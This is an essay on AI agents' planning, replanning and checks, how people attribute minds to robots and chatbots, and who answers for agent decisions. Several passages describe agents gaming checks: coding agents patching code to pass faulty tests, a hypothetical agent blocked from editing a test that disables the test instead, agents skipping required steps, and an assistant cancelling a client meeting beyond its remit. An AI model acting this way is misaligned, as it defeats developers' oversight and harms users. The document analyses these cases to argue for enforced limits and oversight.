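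In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation both causes it to produce a particular later word and makes it choose earlier words that lead up to that word. In their simplest case, "Someone who handles financial records is" should be followed by "an" because the word after that is "accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably produced "an" where it was needed. Suppressing the features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less common, and strengthening them in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models corrected many failures. In couplets, the same models often found a rhyme early but showed little sign of choosing words that led up to it.

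Studies disagree about whether small models plan rhymes. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports both parts of planning in 23 open models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that larger models carry more information about the coming rhyme at the line break. Jacopin tested four models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters and found no plan at the line break. In the most direct test, he replaced all the internal activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He treats this as a limit on where Anthropic's result applies, not a refutation of it, which seems right given how much smaller his models were. His finding is harder to reconcile with the positive results from models of similar size, though differences in method may explain the conflict.

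Even in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the plan covered only one line of verse and specified only its last word. The model worked out the rest word by word, rather like Suchman's navigator from Truk, who starts with a destination and works out the course along the way. None of these experiments shows that an agent has an internal plan for a fifty-step repair, but they do show that a model can be working towards something that appears nowhere in its written plan.

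### When to replan and what to check

Of the measures supported by evidence, repeating the plan takes the least effort, and reminders every five steps raised success across the models Liu and colleagues tested. Rewriting the plan is less dependable. In Oota's experiments, revised plans beat fixed ones for all three models on household tasks, where an agent often can't know where an object is until it looks. On coding tasks, fixed plans did better for two of the three models, by six to eight percentage points. Across all four sets of tasks, revised plans did better in seven of twelve comparisons. A developer would therefore do better to have the agent replan when a result, such as a missing file, contradicts something the remaining steps depend on than to have it replan after every step, though neither study tested this approach.

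An agent can notice a contradiction only if it checks for one, and agents told to check when unsure rarely did. The loop should therefore do the checking, for instance by returning the new state after every action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a validator, a program that blocks impossible actions before they happen, but they leave open whether agents would recover after being blocked. Asking another copy of the model to review each action is no substitute for a validator. When they tried this, the reviewer saw only what the agent had already seen, impossible actions ended almost as many attempts as before, and more attempts ran out of calls.

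A validator needs an exact description of the task. A hospital can write one for its beds, but nobody has one for "fix this bug". Coding agents rely on tests instead, and the agents that kept patching code to satisfy their own faulty test got plenty of feedback, but all of it was misleading. After several failed patches, such an agent ought to question the test as well as the code. A BDI agent drops an intention once it believes the goal is impossible, but the agents in the formal tests hardly ever reached that conclusion, so the loop should limit the number of attempts and give the agent an explicit option to report that the task can't be done.

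### When departing from a plan is competence

GPT-5 mini tends to skip reproduction on easy faults, which looks like competence, because reproduction is meant to locate the bug and a clear report may already do that. An agent that skips validation because its patch looks right lacks this justification, since it has no other evidence that the patch works. Both omissions lower the compliance score, which is a good reason to follow Liu and colleagues in using the score as a warning sign rather than a training target.

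Whether an agent may replace a step in its plan depends on what the step is for. If the step is only a means to the result, the agent may replace it when it has evidence that something else will work. Other steps protect things that the task description leaves out, such as asking before deleting customer records or leaving the test files alone. An agent that skips one of these has failed to follow instructions even if it completes the task perfectly, and measuring task success won't detect the failure.

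A model can ignore a step in its prompt, as Devstral-small did with a plainly stated change of order. Developers should therefore put any step that must happen into the loop, where a program can refuse to delete the records until somebody approves. For the remaining steps, they could write the purpose beside the instruction, as in "reproduce the bug, so that you know you have found the right function". A person who knows the purpose can tell when the step is unnecessary. None of the three studies tested whether a language model can too, but researchers could easily test this with the same faults and the same four phases.

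## How people attribute minds to machines

When a coding agent skips a step of its plan, its developer may say that it thought the step was unnecessary. People attribute thoughts to so many things that we learn little about the agent from her remark. The remark is more informative if it helps her predict which steps the agent will skip next time. Psychologists have often measured how readily people describe machines in mental terms, but people who readily describe a machine this way may still be bad at predicting what it will do.

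### Choosing an explanation for a robot

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed 106 Italian speakers 34 picture stories about iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Each story had three photographs of iCub, for example grasping something, pointing or turning its head. Below them was a slider with a mechanical explanation at one end, such as a malfunction or calibration, and a mental explanation at the other, such as a desire or curiosity. Participants moved the slider from the middle towards the explanation they found more plausible, which gave a score from 0 (mechanical) to 100 (mental).

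The average was 40.73, a slight preference for mechanical explanations, but the averages for single stories ranged from 10 to 78. Marchesi and colleagues concluded that people sometimes choose mental explanations because the overall average was well above 0. This is weak evidence, since the average would be above 0 even if everyone preferred the mechanical explanation but did not move the slider all the way to that end. The spread of the answers is better evidence. One story had an average of 46 and a standard deviation of 42, close to the maximum of about 50 possible for that average. Many participants must therefore have moved the slider close to either end, and some of them chose the mental one.

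Marchesi and colleagues also concluded that it made no difference whether iCub was alone or with people. Their analysis tested whether answers to stories with the same number of people tended to correlate, but not whether stories with people got higher scores. In their published results, the 11 stories with one person average 54, while the 21 without a person (one of which shows a pointing arm) average 35. The stories also differed in what iCub did and how the explanations were worded, so we can't tell whether a person's presence caused the higher scores.

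The study has no human comparison. The researchers tried replacing iCub with a person, but explanations such as "calibration of motors" sounded so strange that participants found the person robotic. The researchers describe an earlier experiment that compared a person and a humanoid robot in the same situations, such as baking a cake and burning it. Participants explained both in much the same mental terms, but were less confident about the robot.

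Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022), in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, reviewed 155 studies and found that people attribute mental states to robots more than to computers, but less than to other people. The person's age and the robot's appearance and behaviour also affect attribution. The sizes of these effects are hard to compare across studies because researchers measure attribution in different ways. Galvez and Hanono (2024) searched 501 papers for valid and reliable questionnaires that measure how people attribute minds to robots. They included only 11 papers and found no standard instrument.

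A high score also doesn't show that someone thinks the robot has a mind. As Datteri (2025) points out, people can attribute beliefs to a robot without thinking that those beliefs exist, and few studies of robots have been designed to examine this. A participant who says iCub turned its head out of curiosity may mean it literally, or may only think that caption is the better of the two.

### Machines that talk

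People describe machines in mental terms even when the machines have no face. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people watched a film of moving triangles and circles and described a chase, a conflict and an escape. In the 1960s, users of Joseph Weizenbaum's simple chatbot ELIZA credited it with understanding and empathy.

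Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to see a mind in a language model's text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Until recently, almost anything that could hold a varied conversation was a person. Coherent replies, emotional wording and the word "I" therefore give a strong impression of a mind, which may persist even when people know that a program produced the text.

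Many users reportedly attribute some degree of consciousness to language models, and frequent users do so more. Marchesi and colleagues found no such effect of familiarity for the iCub robot, but only 17 of their participants had any experience of robots. The chatbot finding could mean that talking to the models strengthens the impression of a mind, or that people who already have that impression talk to them more. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) urges similar caution about a study that followed chatbot users over time. Those who chose to use a chatbot more became more dependent on it, but this doesn't show that the kind of chatbot the researchers assigned them was the cause.

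The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the comparison with ELIZA is unfair to language models, because the impression that the system is saying something wears off quickly with ELIZA but lasts with a language model. Freire and colleagues answer that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. They are right on the second point that the impression could last whether or not it was justified. But users may also be able to predict a better model's answers more accurately from the beliefs they attribute to it. We can't tell which of these is happening from how long the impression lasts.

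### Whether the description improves predictions

Marchesi's participants explained actions they had already seen and were not asked to predict what iCub would do next. *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting* comes closer to testing prediction, because it pairs a version of the same questionnaire with a question about how well participants could predict iCub's actions. Their answers measure how predictable the robot seemed, and people can feel confident in their predictions even when they are often wrong.

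Researchers could directly test whether describing a machine in mental terms helps people predict what it does. They could show three groups the same trajectories of a coding agent, each cut off before an important step. One group would read that the agent wants the test to report success, another that its training rewarded passing tests, and the third would get no description. Everyone would then pick the agent's next action from four options. If the first group picked correctly more often than the others, the mental description would have helped. The researchers would have to write both descriptions before they knew how the trajectories ended, since it is easy to find a desire that fits a known ending.

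Mechanical explanations need the same test, because an explanation can be mechanical and still be wrong. Most of Marchesi's participants were completely unfamiliar with robots, so those who chose calibration as the explanation were probably guessing as much as those who chose curiosity.

### Counterfeit people

Dennett came to see people's readiness to take the intentional stance as a danger. In *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay for *The Atlantic*, he warned that we take this stance towards anything that seems to talk sensibly, and that even experts can hardly resist doing so. Whoever controls programs that pass for human can therefore use them to distract and confuse us and to play on our fears. Because democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, he thought that those who controlled our attention would end up controlling us.

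Dennett called counterfeit people the most dangerous artefacts in human history and wanted laws against creating them. The subheading of his essay says that companies using AI to generate fake people are vandals and should be held liable. Many AI researchers admired Dennett, and Schliesser (2023) remarks in *Counterfeit digital persons* on how scathing he was about them and about companies such as Google and OpenAI.

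The essay need not contradict Dennett's own philosophy, in which any system that we can reliably predict from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. On that view, a program that passes for human might be a real believer, but it could still be a counterfeit person, because being a person involves more than having beliefs. A chess computer is an intentional system, for example, but nobody considers it a person. We also expect a person to keep promises, to have something to lose, and to answer for what they do.

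A companion chatbot that prints "I missed you" invites the user to expect it to behave like someone who missed her. She could probably predict it better by asking what the company behind it wants, which may be for her to keep talking. Dennett's procedure already requires this, since the observer has to work out a system's desires from its purpose, but users can easily mistake the purpose of a system that imitates a person.

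Requiring programs to identify themselves as programs would help against impersonation, because users would know they were not talking to a person. It would help less if Freire and colleagues are right that people may respond to a program as if it had a human mind even when they know it is a program. Developers can also reduce this effect by, for example, not training a shopping assistant to talk about its feelings.

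### The people behind the machine

Suchman warns that people who treat a machine as acting by itself overlook the human work involved. The copier she had studied is an early example. Xerox advertised it with a figure in a scientist's white coat and the promise that users need only press the green button. When customers complained, Suchman filmed actual scientists and engineers having trouble with it. She concluded that people always have to work to make sense of an unfamiliar machine, however good its instructions are. Xerox left this work out when it called the copier self-explanatory.

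In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the expanded 2007 edition of her book, Suchman asked how people produce the effect of a machine that acts, rather than arguing from first principles about whether machines are agents. She proposed studying the wider networks of people and production around the machine. She thought that people draw the boundary of "the machine", wherever it falls, and that drawing it carries responsibilities.

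In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, Suchman (2023) argued that almost everyone who debates whether AI is dangerous or beneficial assumes that it is a single thing. She thought that criticism of AI could strengthen this assumption and the idea that AI acts on its own. She preferred to read the term "AI" as a label for techniques that extract statistical correlations from large datasets. She also argued that the term's vagueness helps AI's promoters, because journalists and policymakers who aren't sure what it refers to assume that somebody else knows.

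Other researchers have found the same vagueness. Bender (2026) lists unrelated technologies that are all called artificial intelligence, including programs that calculate the shapes of proteins, play chess, recommend products and match photographs of faces. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic polysemy in AI discourse*, argue that words such as "agent" carry both a narrow technical meaning and a human one. A company can sell an "agent", meaning a language model in a loop, to customers who picture an employee. *Creating certainty where there is none*, a study of public statements by influential technology commentators, finds that the commentators credit AI with agency while obscuring the people who develop it.

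Describing machines as if they had minds leaves out some of the work people do when they use them. In the field study *Feeding the Brain and Selling the Soul*, St. Gray, Kochever and Zarei (2026) spent nine months using language models as mock customers, creative partners and junior researchers in their own research on future cars. As a mock customer, one model listed 30 plausible car trips for an invented schoolteacher, including a visit to an animal shelter. The team had not thought of a trip to bring home a first dog, although some of them had made one. But when they asked for something new, the models repeated an earlier trip about half the time. The team's own work shifted from doing research to checking outputs.

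A sentence like "the AI found the customers' needs" can omit the work people did. The three researchers customised the personas by hand, spotted the repetitions and had to judge what the trips were worth. Their account covers only their own work, with models from 2024, so it can't show how common this is.

However, a description can leave people out and still be true. "The court refused the appeal" leaves out the clerks and lawyers, but we can still learn from it what will happen to the prisoner, and anyone can look up which judges were responsible. Suchman's criticism applies most strongly when nobody can find out which people were responsible for what a machine did.

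### When avoiding mental terms misleads

Some critics conclude that we should stop using mental terms for these systems. Freire and colleagues cite cognitive scientists who think it dangerous to attribute even a limited kind of knowledge to language models, because it misleads people about the models' limits. But refusing to use mental terms can also mislead people about a system's abilities.

Suppose a developer has blocked her coding agent from editing the test file. If she thinks of the agent as a text generator with a rule attached, she'll expect only some failed edits. If she attributes to it the goal of making the test report success, she'll expect it to look for another way, such as changing the settings so that the test never runs or altering a file the test depends on. She'll then know what else to check. If the agent never tries anything like this, she has learned that the second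 description was wrong.

Mechanical language can leave people out just as mental language can. "The system produced an unexpected output" and "the AI decided" both omit whoever chose the system and whoever failed to test it. Suchman's complaint is therefore a reason to add people to both kinds of description.

Freire and colleagues recommend describing one capacity at a time, according to the evidence for it. The developer could write that the coding agent pursues a passing test even when she blocks the obvious route, and say in how many runs she saw this. This describes the agent in mental terms within a definite scope, without implying anything about whether it is conscious or cares about her.

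### What an agent should show

The copier in Suchman's study could detect only the user actions that changed its state. In 2007 she thought the same analysis applied to the newest conversational interfaces. Today's agents have access to much more, including files, calendars and email, but users often can't tell how much. When a program talks like a colleague, users may assume it has noticed what a colleague would have.

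Mirsky and colleagues use the example of a personal assistant asked to organise a busy week. The table adds invented details to show what the interface could display beside each sentence of the assistant's report.

| Sentence in the report | What the interface should show |
|---|---|
| "You're free on Thursday afternoon." | The calendar that the program read and when it read it, with a note that it has no access to the family calendar |
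| "You like to keep Fridays clear." | The three declined invitations behind this inference, and a way to correct it |
| "I've moved your dental appointment." | The request that the program sent, the surgery's reply, and a way to undo the change |
| "Ana is happy with the new time." | Ana's message, or a note that she has not replied |

The program that runs the loop should fill in the right-hand column from its own records. If the language model wrote both columns, the user would have two fluent accounts and no way to check either. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation can make people more likely to accept a recommendation without identifying what it was based on. They want interfaces to keep links to the evidence and let users correct the premises.

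The second row matters most for the intentional stance. In its report, the assistant attributes a preference to the user, possibly wrongly. She may have declined those invitations because of a course that has since ended. If she can see the evidence, she can correct the assumption once, before the assistant clears her Fridays for another month.

An interface also has to show what the agent may do without asking. Mirsky and colleagues observe that users usually state the result they want far more clearly than how much authority they are giving the agent. A user may be happy to let the assistant move a routine appointment but not cancel an important meeting. Asking for approval every time is a poor solution because constant requests burden users, and their approval means little if they lack the time or information to judge. It would be better to let users set limits in advance, such as "never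 cancel anything that involves a client", and have the agent's loop enforce them.

### Who answers for a decision

Suppose an AI assistant wrongly cancels a client meeting, and the company that sells it reports that "the assistant decided to cancel". This may be a good description of the assistant's behaviour, since it distinguishes the cancellation from a calendar crash and suggests that similar instructions could lead to more cancellations. But it doesn't establish who should apologise to the client or pay for the lost business.

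Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that responsibility can't pass to a language model, however capable it becomes. To make a commitment, a speaker has to belong to a practice in which others can challenge the commitment, impose sanctions and withdraw the speaker's standing. No test performance makes a system part of such a practice. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system a place in one, but the assistant that cancelled the meeting doesn't have such a place.

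Fenoglio also thinks it is a category mistake to say that agents pursue goals, but this doesn't follow from his point about responsibility. A guard dog can want to reach an intruder, and we can predict where it will run, but its owner still pays for the damage. In the same way, we can explain the cancellation by the assistant's goal of freeing up time and still hold people responsible for it.

A useful report would describe both what the assistant did and the circumstances in which it acted. It might say that the assistant had read the calendar but not the email in which the client confirmed, that it cancelled the meeting at 10.42, and that it had cancelled other unconfirmed meetings when users asked for a lighter week. It would also say which team at the company chose to ship the product with cancellation switched on, and whether the user had seen the setting. If she had clicked "approve",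 the report should include what was on her screen at the time, because a user who approved "tidy up Thursday" did not knowingly approve the loss of a client.

If the company's test runs had shown the assistant cancelling unconfirmed meetings whenever a user asked for a lighter week, its engineers could have predicted this cancellation from the assistant's goal. That would make it harder for the company to claim that nobody could have foreseen the assistant's decision. The better a description of a machine's goals predicts its behavior, the harder it is for people who had that description to say that the machine surprised them.
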